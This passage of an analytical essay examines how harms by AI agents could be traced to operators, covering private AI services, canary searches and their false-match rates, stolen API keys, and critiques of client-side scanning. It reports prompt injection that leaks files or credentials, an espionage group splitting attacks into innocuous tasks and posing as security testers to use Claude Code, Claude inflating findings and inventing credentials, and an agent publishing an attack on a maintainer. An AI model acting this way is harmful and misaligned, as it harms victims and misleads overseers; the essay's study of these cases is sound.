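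Confer is an independent assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, the user's device generates and stores the key that encrypts conversations. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that the design is meant to stop the operator, hackers and the police from reading the data. But Confer has accounts. Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service* lists a limit of 20 messages a day for free users and a $35 monthly plan. Confer presumably has to count each free user's messages to enforce the limit, and a subscription normally leaves a payment record. So Confer could probably tell a court that someone was a customer, but not what they had asked.

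| Service | What the provider can't see | Can it tie a request to an account? | Abuse controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Requests and answers | Not by design | Device check, usage limits, blocked tokens |
| Meta's Private Processing | Messages, answers and classifier results | Not by design; some features may reveal an internet address | App check, usage limits, limits on web searches |
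| Confer | Conversations | Probably knows how much an account uses the service | Message limits on free accounts |

Smaller companies may soon offer the same thing. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source private AI service that runs on commercially available Intel and NVIDIA hardware. In a test with a small Llama model, its software added less than 10% to the model's computing time. Its designers object that Apple both runs the original service and vouches for its hardware, and they rely on the chip makers to vouch for theirs. If such services become common, an operator will be able to avoid a canary search without giving up hosted models.

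### When a private assistant can act

The three services started with fairly harmless tasks or ordinary chat. An agent that can send messages and make bookings is a greater risk to other people and also weakens its user's privacy. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the system would start using Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including agents' use of tools. Apple kept its privacy requirements and its control over the software.

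Matthew Green, a cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, responded with *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He accepts that the protection against Apple and Google probably works. But suppose Ann asks her agent to arrange a business dinner. It reads her messages to learn who is free and who has allergies, then asks an outside search engine for a restaurant. If it sends thirty facts about her guests, the search company learns them no matter how well Apple protects its servers. Someone could also email Ann hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking her files.

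Green also worries that an agent that can read everything on Ann's phone and send messages could report her to the police. In his view, the difference between a helpful agent and a government spy is mainly "a matter of prompting", with perhaps some extra training. A private server would not prevent this, because it would still carry out an instruction to report her.

Public software logs help only partly. Meta records a fingerprint of each system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, but keeps the prompt itself private. Outside researchers can tell that the instructions have changed but can't read the new ones. To confirm that a system has no standing means of identification, they would need to inspect the instructions as well as the code.

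### What investigators still have

An agent's outside actions leave evidence whether or not the vendor keeps its prompts. Chocron and colleagues note that agents use many of the same accounts, networks and communication systems as people, and are not inherently more anonymous. If an agent emails Ben a blackmail demand, the police could investigate as follows.

1. Ben's copy of the email identifies the mail service. The service may have the address from which someone opened the account, and an internet provider or hosting company may know who was using that address.
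2. The demand for payment gives them a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet to follow. In 2021, the US Justice Department traced the ransom from the Colonial Pipeline attack through Bitcoin's public ledger and recovered 63.7 bitcoins.
3. Logs from any computer the agent broke into may show which servers it used and what it took. The operator probably paid someone for those servers.
4. Once the police have a suspect, they can get a warrant for the suspect's laptop. It may hold the agent's instructions, its saved memory and the key it used to call the model. The key would lead them to the vendor account, if there is one.

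Private services can also leave evidence on the user's device. WhatsApp lets people export a report of what they sent to Private Processing, with times and answers, but they have to turn on this feature first.

Investigators can also identify people from what they reveal about themselves. In the dark-web case where the government obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT account, *Forbes* reported that investigators identified the suspect from personal details he had told an undercover agent, and didn't need OpenAI's data to find him. The case is good evidence that ordinary investigation can work, although the suspect was using a chatbot, not operating an AI agent.

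A better-known agent case is less encouraging. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Investigators hadn't found the operator, but Shambaugh later wrote that the operator had contacted him anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. He still didn't have a name. Publicity can prompt a careless or embarrassed operator to come forward, but probably not a blackmailer.

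The operator also told Shambaugh that the agent had switched between several companies' models, so no single vendor saw everything it did. A canary search might have found some of its activity, but only if the right vendor participated. The problem also occurs outside experiments: Chocron and colleagues mention a lone hacker who used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1 against several Mexican government bodies.

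Ordinary investigation can also invade privacy. The FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone service for criminals, and by June 2021 it and its partners had collected about 27 million messages. The operation led to more than 800 arrests. Its defenders can say that it targeted a service sold to criminals and eventually ended, whereas a vendor's log covers everyone indefinitely.

### Whether investigators can keep up

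Chocron and colleagues argue that the problem with working case by case is "throughput, not feasibility", because agents act at machine speed. Their closest evidence comes from software security. The US standards agency NIST added details to nearly 42,000 vulnerability reports in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew and it had to start prioritising the most serious vulnerabilities.

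The comparison shows that a manual process can fall behind even when its staff work much faster. But each vulnerability report is a separate piece of work, whereas one arrest can deal with thousands of messages. Suppose agents cause 10,000 incidents in a year and a police unit can investigate 400 operators. If 200 operators are responsible, the unit can cope, provided it can tell which incidents share an operator. If 5,000 are responsible, it will miss most of the operators. Nobody has published a count of operators that would show which case is closer to reality.

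The FBI has overstated this kind of problem before. For months it said that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 locked phones in a single year, and it used the number to argue for guaranteed access. In May 2018 it admitted that it had miscounted, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That was still a lot of phones, but a much weaker case for changing everyone's security.

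The argument from speed is stronger when harm is continuing. A blackmail victim can't wait three months for records from four companies. Some harm can be stopped without finding the operator, as when Hugging Face contained its attacker before learning whose agent it was. A mail service can close the account that is threatening Ben. But the agent can open another account, and if its vendor keeps no records and can't link requests to a customer, nobody at the vendor can use Ben's report to shut the agent down.

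## Does a match point to the right party?

Shutting an agent down quickly helps only if the vendor shuts down the right one. Message franking checks one reported message against one stamp, so accidental errors are unlikely. A canary search compares a set of signals with every session in a time window, so even a low error rate can implicate many innocent people. Under either method, even a correct match identifies only an account, and its owner may have had nothing to do with the harm.

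### One guilty session among 10,000 others

Suppose the police work five semantic signals into their replies to a scam agent. When the agent read them, the vendor was running one guilty session and 10,000 others. In their conversation test, Chocron and colleagues found 96.4% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. At those rates the vendor should expect 10,000 × 0.015 = 150 innocent matches, and the chance that any given match is the right one is

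0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6%.

A matching session has a 99.4% chance of being innocent, not 1.5%, because innocent sessions vastly outnumber guilty ones.

Chocron and colleagues compare the result to the alerts of an intrusion-detection system, which staff have to review before anyone acts. Narrowing 10,001 sessions to about 151 helps with that review. But someone may have to read up to 150 innocent customers' conversations to find the abusive session, and a vendor that suspended every match would cut off about 150 innocent customers along with the abuser.

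The police could instead repeat the test with new signals and keep only the sessions that match every time. The table shows two cases. In the first, each round is independent of the others. In the second, some innocent sessions are much more prone to matching, with 200 of the 10,000 matching half the time and the rest about 0.5% of the time. This still gives 150 false matches in the first round.

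| Rounds | Chance the guilty session is still on the list | Innocent sessions left, independent rounds | Chance a match is right | Innocent sessions left, some prone to matching | Chance a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 150 | 0.6% | 150 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 2.3 | 29% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.03 | 96% | 25 | 3.5% |

Three independent rounds would be good evidence, although they would miss the abusive session about one time in ten. In the second case, three rounds would still leave 25 innocent people on the list.

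The second case is probably closer to the truth. A customer who writes long, angry messages full of personal detail will still do so in the next round. The classifier may also repeat its mistakes, for example by labeling the same person's sarcasm as anger each time. Drawing new signals helps less than expected, because two random sets of five from a list of 30 share at least one signal 63% of the time.

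Chocron and colleagues warn that knowing how common each property is doesn't show how often properties occur together. Their hacking test suggests that properties cluster heavily. An unmarked session set off 6.3 of the 28 property detectors on average, or 22.5%. If the detectors fired independently, about one unmarked session in 34,000 would set off all seven detectors in a randomly chosen set (0.225⁷). The measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times higher. The test used only 150 unmarked sessions, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. A few sessions apparently set off nearly all the detectors, and they would tend to match whatever properties the police planted.

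Waiting a few hours between rounds would remove many innocent sessions, because they would have ended. But the scam agent might have started a new session too, so the vendor would have to compare accounts instead. A large customer with 500 sessions open in each window would then match in almost every round, because it would have a 99.9% chance of at least one false match each time.

A unique string avoids most of this. The code RMA-7T4Q19 ends in six characters, which allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Even if each of the 10,000 other sessions contained a random code in the same format, the chance that any of them had this one would be about 1 in 218,000, so one match is enough. Rewriting the incoming text still defeats this method.

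Even a match on a unique string shows only that the text appeared in a session. If Ben's email program has an AI assistant that summarises his messages, the assistant's session will contain the string too, as will the session of any moderation system that checked the conversation. To tell the scammer from the victim, the vendor has to look at how the text arrived and what the agent did next.

### An account is not a culprit

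A vendor that finds the right session knows which account it ran under, but that account may belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, took AI companies' API keys (the passwords programs use to call a model) from organisations they broke into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Even if the retailer had planted a perfect canary, the match would have led to the earlier victim. Anthropic lists this cover as a benefit of stealing a key, along with resale value and free computing.

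In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' legitimate use. A vendor looking at one account at a time could have mistaken this for minor misuse by several unrelated customers.

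A vendor can reduce the harm to an innocent owner by revoking the stolen key and leaving the rest of the account running. It can also compare the matching session with the account's usual locations, hours and type of work. Anthropic says credential theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Keeping some records can therefore protect the account holder as well as the person the agent harmed.

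Resold access puts more parties between the account and the culprit. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. The customers thought that Kimi was answering them. The requests came through a proxy service with 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If one of those customers had been running a scam agent, Anthropic could have found the session but would have had only the false name on the account. Investigators would have needed the proxy service's records to trace the session to Moonshot, and then Moonshot's records to identify the customer.

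Sometimes an account holder's own agent does the damage because someone else has redirected it. A Russian-speaking criminal group sent malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over its credentials, including keys for several companies' models. The group used those keys to attack the same company and unrelated targets. An investigator tracing the leak would have identified the company that suffered it, and one tracing the later attacks could have done the same.

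Chocron and colleagues say that in such cases the operator's account remains responsible for the session, but the outside attacker is the immediate cause. They argue that this should change what happens after attribution, not whether it happens. That seems right as long as the first step is a warning. If the vendor starts by giving the police the operator's name, the distinction may come too late to help the operator.

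### Many agents, many accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which any single session would have revealed little about the whole. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

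The group's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The group's software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

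A canary in one victim's files might have led to an agent whose instructions described a routine security test. The vendor would have had to examine the rest of the account to see an espionage campaign, and examining one account would not have been enough. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

The sessions were also imperfect evidence of what happened. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that didn't work. A prosecutor who relied on the session alone might accuse someone of a break-in that never succeeded. The obvious way to check is to compare the session with the victim's own logs.

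If an ordinary business runs 200 agents under one account and one starts harassing customers, the account identifies the business but not the faulty agent. A vendor that suspends the account also stops the other 199. Giving each agent its own key would let the vendor stop only the one that matched.

### Copied messages and framed senders

There is a similar dispute about who counts as the source in encrypted messaging, where WhatsApp objects that tracing would identify the wrong people. If Ann sees a rumour on a website and pastes it into a chat, the system treats her as its originator, even though she didn't write it. The same happens if she shares a screenshot of a message or retypes it. If 500 people independently copy the same rumour, a search for the earliest match finds whoever sent it first. Tracing under India's rule 4(2) can also identify the wrong person when a message comes from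 abroad.

Supporters of tracing can reply that identifying the originator only gives police a lead. The police can ask Ann where she found the rumour, and a prosecutor still has to prove that she committed an offence. Supporters can also argue that someone who brings a dangerous rumour into a new group bears some responsibility for it. Both replies have merit, but the first depends on police treating the result with caution, because an arrest or phone seizure can do serious harm even if a court later clears the person.

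A separate objection is that a modified app can frame Ann by putting her name into an unsigned originator tag. The platform's signature in source tracking prevents this. But a signature can't correct the mistake of treating Ann as the originator of text she copied, because the app never learns where she found it.

A franked report also cannot show who was using Ann's account. Anthropic's report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to browsers it controlled, and copied the victims' conversations in bulk. A linked device can normally send messages as well as read them. If the group had sent a threat that way, a franked report would have correctly identified the account, but the victim would have been accused of sending the threat.

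The designs differ in who could fabricate evidence against Ann without taking over her account.

| Design | Who could fabricate evidence against Ann | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Message franking | The platform, or a thief with its secret key | Neither sender nor recipient can compute the stamp |
| Unsigned originator tag inside the message | Anyone with a modified app | None |
| Signed source tracking | The platform, or a thief with its keys | Other users can't forge the platform's signature |
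| Vendor's stored output tags | The vendor, or someone who gets Ann's agent to repeat a text | The recorded time and the surrounding session |
| Signed session record | Whoever controls the recording software or its key | A recorder independent of the agent |
| Canary search | The vendor, or anyone who can get the canary to Ann's agent | Secrecy of the canary and the context in which the agent read it |
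| Case-by-case investigation | Anyone who can plant a convincing false trail | Comparison of several independent records |

Message franking is good at identifying the right party because a platform has little reason to frame a particular user, and the people who do have a motive, Ann's correspondents, can't forge the stamp. A canary search requires trusting more people. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and that only legitimate authorities can make requests. Under those assumptions, an attacker can't make the vendor report a match that isn't in its logs. But a real match can still point to the wrong party, because any agent that reads the canary will match, including an innocent company's support agent that received the same text from someone else.

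A dishonest authority could deliberately incriminate an agent by sending it the canary. It could also find a passage it knew Ann's agent had already read and later claim that the passage was a canary. Requiring the authority to lodge a dated commitment to the canary and its intended recipient before planting it would partly address this, because a judge could later check that the authority hadn't changed either one. The judge would also need to see the part of the session that shows how the text arrived, since the commitment wouldn't reveal whether the authority had secretly sent the canary elsewhere.

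### Agents outside any vendor's records

Every calculation so far assumes that the guilty session is in the vendor's records. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, every match is false. Suppose the police search ten vendors, each with 10,000 open sessions, for an agent that none of them hosts. One round would produce about 1,500 innocent matches. Even with three independent rounds, there would be a 29% chance that at least one innocent session matched in all three, and investigators might mistake it for the culprit.

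Open-weight models are close enough to the best hosted ones for this to matter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The gap seems somewhat wider for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). But the lag varies by task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find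 known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

A model that is months behind can also be dangerous. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, attackers can study the fix to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser. The model built working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each.

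Yet serious attackers have continued to use hosted models. The state-backed espionage group could presumably have obtained its own hardware, but it used Claude Code. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. The Russian group that hijacked WhatsApp accounts also relied on Claude, and the group's targets included Ukrainian government bodies and companies that make drone parts.

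Convenience is probably part of the reason. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so loading it at one byte per parameter would take about 1.1 TB of memory, or 14 graphics processors with 80 GB each. Most people would have to rent them, and the rental company would have a payment record, though not necessarily the prompts. Many operators prefer to call an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, such as Fireworks AI. Chocron and colleagues count those companies as vendors, so a canary search can still reach such an agent if the host keeps logs and agrees to take part.

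These cases show that a canary search could reach some capable attackers, but they don't show what share. A vendor can ban only people who use its service, so its reports leave out everyone who runs a model privately. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack may still have been within vendors' reach, because open-source agent software can call a hosted model.

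Operators can also divide work among vendors. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio mixed real gig workers in among the personas, and these workers chose from replies suggested by another company's model. It used a third type of model to produce profile pictures. A canary in a victim's message might therefore have reached Claude, the other company's model or a person, depending on which profile the victim matched with.

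Even the right Claude session might not have revealed the fraud. Anthropic says the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any one conversation. To see the fraud, someone had to combine the conversations with the victims' knowledge that the apps had promised real people.

Resellers limit what a vendor can do after a match. An honest reseller can look up its own customer and continue the trace, but a fraudulent one can move the traffic to another account. Anthropic says that it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, and that the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool.

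### A trial on real traffic

Vendors and researchers could settle much of this by running a trial on real traffic where they already knew the right answers. Chocron and colleagues measured their 1.5% rate on synthetic conversations, and no vendor appears to have published an equivalent test on its own logs.

In such a trial, volunteers would run harmless agents from known accounts while outside investigators, who hadn't been told which accounts were involved, planted canaries and sent requests. Some volunteers would use a borrowed key, buy access from a reseller or let planted text redirect their agents. Others would divide the work between two vendors. A few would run open-weight models on their own computers, so the correct answer would be "no match". The investigators would have to name the session, the account and the person responsible, and would get a separate score for each.

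The vendor would search all the sessions open at the time, but researchers would receive only the number of matches outside the volunteers' accounts. Nearly all of those matches would be false, but the vendor would have to check separately for assistants and moderation systems that had read a canary. An independent auditor should confirm the counts, because a vendor that wants to promote its tracing system has a reason to report good results.

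The trial would need to be large. If a search produced no false matches in 300,000 unrelated sessions, and the sessions were independent, researchers could be 95% confident that the false-match rate was below about 1 in 100,000. Reaching that total would take 30 windows of 10,000 sessions each, with no long-running session counted twice. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 10,000 sessions would produce a false match about one time in ten.

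The trial should also repeat the search on the same sessions with new signals, because the case for semantic canaries depends heavily on whether the same innocent sessions match again. If only about 0.03 innocent sessions per 10,000 still matched after three rounds, a match could justify pausing an agent while someone investigated. If the figure were 25 per 10,000, a vendor would need a unique string or some other evidence before acting against anyone.

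## Does the power stay within its purpose?

A trial on real traffic could show how often a canary search finds the right account, but not what else people would search for once the tool existed. A vendor that can find a blackmailer's session from one string can find a whistleblower's the same way. Critics call the spread of a surveillance tool to new uses function creep, and their most detailed arguments about it concern client-side scanning.

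### The argument of *Bugs in our Pockets*

Two months after Apple announced its plan to scan iCloud photos, fourteen security researchers published what became the standard critique. Several of them had also written *Keys Under Doormats*. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, make many objections, but the one about widening rests on four premises:

1. The list of what the scanner looks for has to be secret, because publishing images of child abuse is a crime.
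2. Changing the list is easy. New entries arrive with ordinary software updates, and adding a protest leader's photograph takes no more work than adding an abuse image.
3. Users can't check the list, because their phones hold only fingerprints.
4. Governments will ask for additions. The European Union already wanted scanning to cover terrorism and organised crime.

So only law and company policy would limit the scanner to its original purpose, and Abelson and colleagues consider that too weak a safeguard for software on more than a billion devices.

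They also point out that the expense of surveillance protects people. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so the police had to choose their targets. Once a scanner is on every phone, one more search costs almost nothing, and the same is true of searching a vendor's log.

Apple had promised to list only images that child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied. Abelson and colleagues reply that Russia and Belarus could submit the same list, and that Apple could abandon the rule under pressure. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. But they also mention that Apple objected strongly in 2016 to surveillance functions that the government wanted in its software. The first three premises describe the technology and are largely right about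 Apple's design. The fourth is a political forecast, and it leaves open how often companies would give in.

### Replies from defenders of scanning

Levy and Robinson, the British officials who defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), accept much of this. They agree that a government might coerce the people who manage the list, and they assume that at least one of those people has a sexual interest in children. They also worry that a regulator with wider duties could secretly add terrorist images. But companies already scan photos on their own servers with similar lists, and Levy and Robinson had seen no evidence over the years that service owners had manipulated them. Antivirus programs, they add, already have more power over a computer than a scanner inside a messaging app would. (Abelson and colleagues answer that antivirus software works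 for the device's owner, and a scanner works against them.)

Their best reply is that human moderators review the matches. If someone secretly added pictures of cats to the list, the matches would go first to the messaging company's moderators, who would see that the pictures were only of cats. An attacker would therefore need to control both the list and the moderators.

They also suggest a way to make the list checkable:

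1. The list's managers hash every entry, then hash the results in pairs until one short value remains, and publish that value. Changing any entry changes it.
2. Every phone ties its queries to the published value, so a query against a different list fails.
3. Outside auditors inspect the images themselves and confirm that all of them show child abuse.

The first two steps would expose a special list for one country. The third needs a change in the law, because auditors would have to look at illegal images.

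Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic proofs for the same purpose. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the list. The service could prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, was not on it, and users would eventually find out about false matches. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) adds checks to the verdicts of a system that keeps both the user's file and the list private. These designs substantially weaken the third premise, but someone still has to think of a particular image before asking for proof that it is not on the list.

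### What happened when researchers attacked the fingerprints

A checkable list helps only if a match reliably identifies something on the list. Outsiders extracted Apple's fingerprinting program, NeuralHash, from its devices about two weeks after the announcement. Within 48 hours of the program's publication, people had made pairs of unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) notes that some images collide, or share a NeuralHash fingerprint, even though nobody altered them to match. Abelson and colleagues show two such pairs from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures. Two is very few among some 98 trillion possible pairs, but if the 96-bit fingerprints were random, the chance of even one collision would be about one in 800 trillion. NeuralHash is supposed to give similar pictures similar fingerprints,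 so some collisions are unavoidable.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues forced collisions systematically. They used fingerprints of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the secret list, then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures to match them. They succeeded with 90.8%, and most of the changes were hard to see. A government could use this method to repurpose a scanner without changing the list. It could alter a protest image to match an existing entry, spread it on social media and wait for the scanner to report who had saved it. An audit of the list would find nothing wrong, although an honest moderator would notice that the reported pictures showed a protest.

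The opposite attack makes a listed image unrecognisable to the scanner. Struppek and colleagues changed the fingerprints of 98% to 100% of pictures with alterations that people would hardly notice. Some ordinary edits changed more than a quarter of a fingerprint's bits, though moderate compression changed only about 2%.

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five other fingerprinting methods, including Facebook's PDQ. More than 99.9% of their altered images escaped a match while still looking much like the originals. A service could accept looser matches to catch them, but Jain and colleagues estimate that this would probably flag over a billion of the about 4.5 billion images shared each day on the big encrypted services. Pressure to catch evaders could therefore lead a service to flag more images even if nobody wanted to search for new kinds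 of content.

The most troubling experiment hid a second purpose in the fingerprinting program. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, imagined that a government agency supplies the program to messaging companies. They trained ten models, each of which had to recognise copies of listed images and also the face of one chosen person. The models flagged a median of 67% of new photographs of that person, against about 1% for ordinary models. They were as good as the ordinary models at finding copies (59.2 against 59.4 on a standard score) and raised about as many false alarms. A single extra entry on the list activated the face search, and the researchers could disguise that entry as an ordinary illegal image. (They used dog photographs as the "illegal" ones.)

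They argue that an auditor with the model and the list of fingerprints would miss the second purpose, but they didn't test this on real auditors. Performance varied widely between targets, and about half of the photographs that matched a target's entry showed someone else. The agency would also need to see the flagged photographs, so the attack works if the law requires matches to go straight to the authority that supplied the program, but fails if independent moderators review them first.

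Other ways of repurposing a scanner would be easier to notice. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) adapted one to watch chosen places and reached a surveillance rate above 40%, but only after corrupting 5% of the list. America's main list reportedly has more than five million entries, so an attacker would need to corrupt about 250,000 of them. Hooda also found that more robust detection of illegal images made this surveillance easier.

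Publishing all the fingerprints would make audits simpler, but the fingerprints reveal something about the pictures. Struppek and colleagues used only NeuralHash values to guess which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to, and were right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reconstructs images from the fingerprints of four methods, including NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) examines the same risk when a company collects fingerprints of its users' pictures, and proposes a defence. Until such defences are reliable, a public list could expose the abused children in the pictures.

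### Powers that widened and powers that did not

These experiments show what someone could do. Whether people actually widen narrow tools is a question for history, and there are several clear examples.

- **Website blocking in Britain.** BT introduced a system called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block pages with images of child abuse. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that offered pirated films.
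- **Contact tracing in Singapore.** The government said it would use its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited such access to seven categories of serious crime.
- **American phone records.** Officials interpreted a section of the 2001 Patriot Act about business records as permission to collect records of most domestic calls in bulk. Congress ended the practice in 2015.
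- **Originator tracing in India.** The 2026 amendments applied rule 4(2) to synthetic media, though they didn't add to the offences that justify an order.

China's Green Dam is the example closest to client-side scanning. In 2009 the government told computer makers to install this program, which it advertised as a pornography filter. Abelson and colleagues report that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Its flaws let any website a user visited take over the computer. After protests, the government made the program optional on home computers. Green Dam's purpose didn't widen, because the political search terms were in it from the start, but it shows that users can't rely on an official description of a scanner. The keyword filters that *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes in popular Chinese mobile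 games are even weaker evidence that scanning spreads beyond its original purpose, because they were always meant for censorship.

Other powers have stayed narrow. German law forbids the police to use records from the country's lorry tolls. The ban stayed in force during a long hunt for a man who was shooting at lorries on motorways, and after his arrest in 2013, when the head of the federal criminal police called for access. The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built in 2020 kept its record of encounters on people's phones, so there was no central list for the police to demand. Companies have scanned their servers for known abuse images since about 2009, and the critics' main examples of powers widening come from elsewhere.

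Much of the rest of the case in *Bugs in our Pockets* is prediction. Abelson and colleagues expected that courts would order scans for intimate images shared without consent, that copyright owners would then sue, and that someone would propose face recognition to find missing children. These predictions are plausible, particularly after Newzbin2, but Apple never launched its scanner, so nobody could observe what governments would have asked the company to do.

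Nobody has counted how many narrow powers governments have created and how many of those later widened, so we can't tell from these cases how often it happens. Any count would also miss changes made in secret. The examples do suggest that widening is common enough to plan for, and that governments find it especially tempting to put an existing central record to new uses.

### From one canary to any phrase

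A vendor's log is such a record. The software that searches it for a canary's planted code could also search it for a slogan without new engineering. Semantic canaries are even more adaptable. A vendor that has built a classifier for angry callers could replace it with one for people planning a strike.

The vendor or a judge could notice a suspicious search if they saw the search terms, but private set intersection would hide those terms from the vendor. The people whose sessions the vendor searched would have no way to know that a search was suspicious.

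The tool would be narrower if the vendor's software accepted only random codes that an independent registrar had issued in advance. The software would then reject a slogan automatically. But Ben could no longer use his old messages as evidence, and the police could no longer use semantic canaries.

Even a registered code could be misused. Suppose an authority placed one on a web page with advice for strikers. Every agent that read the page would match, so a search for the code would list the page's readers. The vendor could refuse to release any result with more than, say, three matches, since a search for one scammer shouldn't produce 4,000. The authority might get around this limit by giving each visitor a different code and making 4,000 separate requests. A monthly limit on requests would stop that, so the vendor needs both limits.

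Rules about who may be traced are harder to build into software. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for a national system of agent identities in China, warns that an authority allowed to trace agents for serious crimes may later trace them for minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. It treats this as a governance problem that no protocol can solve, and relies on institutions to detect and reverse it.

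### Whether a recipient's report can widen

Message franking is much harder to extend beyond its purpose, because Facebook can check only what comes from a participant's phone. A government could seize phones or recruit informants in group chats, but each phone would expose only its owner's conversations. This fits Kamara and colleagues' conclusion that user reporting and metadata analysis are the methods most likely to preserve the guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

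The danger is that an app update could turn franking into client-side scanning by making Ben's phone automatically report every message that matched a list. Facebook could also verify each match. But the update would have to reach users' phones, where researchers could examine it, as they did with NeuralHash in about two weeks. An AI vendor, by contrast, could change what it searches for on its own servers, leaving outsiders nothing to inspect.

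### How small answers add up

Limiting what each search reveals helps less than it seems to, because the same authority can search again. Suppose a vendor answers only yes or no when asked whether any session in a given period contained a phrase. By halving the period each time, an investigator can use 16 questions to find which of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month contained the phrase.

The investigator can also recover text by asking yes-or-no questions. If a journalist's session contains "my source is" followed by a name, the next character is one of 26 letters or a space. Five questions are enough to identify it if each can ask about several characters at once, because five answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. A ten-letter name would take 50 questions, and no single answer would reveal much on its own.

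Safety alerts can add up the same way, even without new messages. If a vendor changed its classifier and reviewed the same stored conversations again, it would get another set of answers about them. Ten yes-or-no reviews can produce 1,024 different patterns of answers, enough in principle to give each of 1,000 customers a different one. A system such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing therefore needs to limit the total number of answers about each session as well as the size of each answer.

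### CLIOPATRA

Combining many people's data can also fail to hide any one of them. Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. It works in four stages:

1. A small model summarises each chat and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small.
3. A larger model writes a short description of each group.
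4. Another model rates how well each description protects privacy, and the system removes those with low scores.

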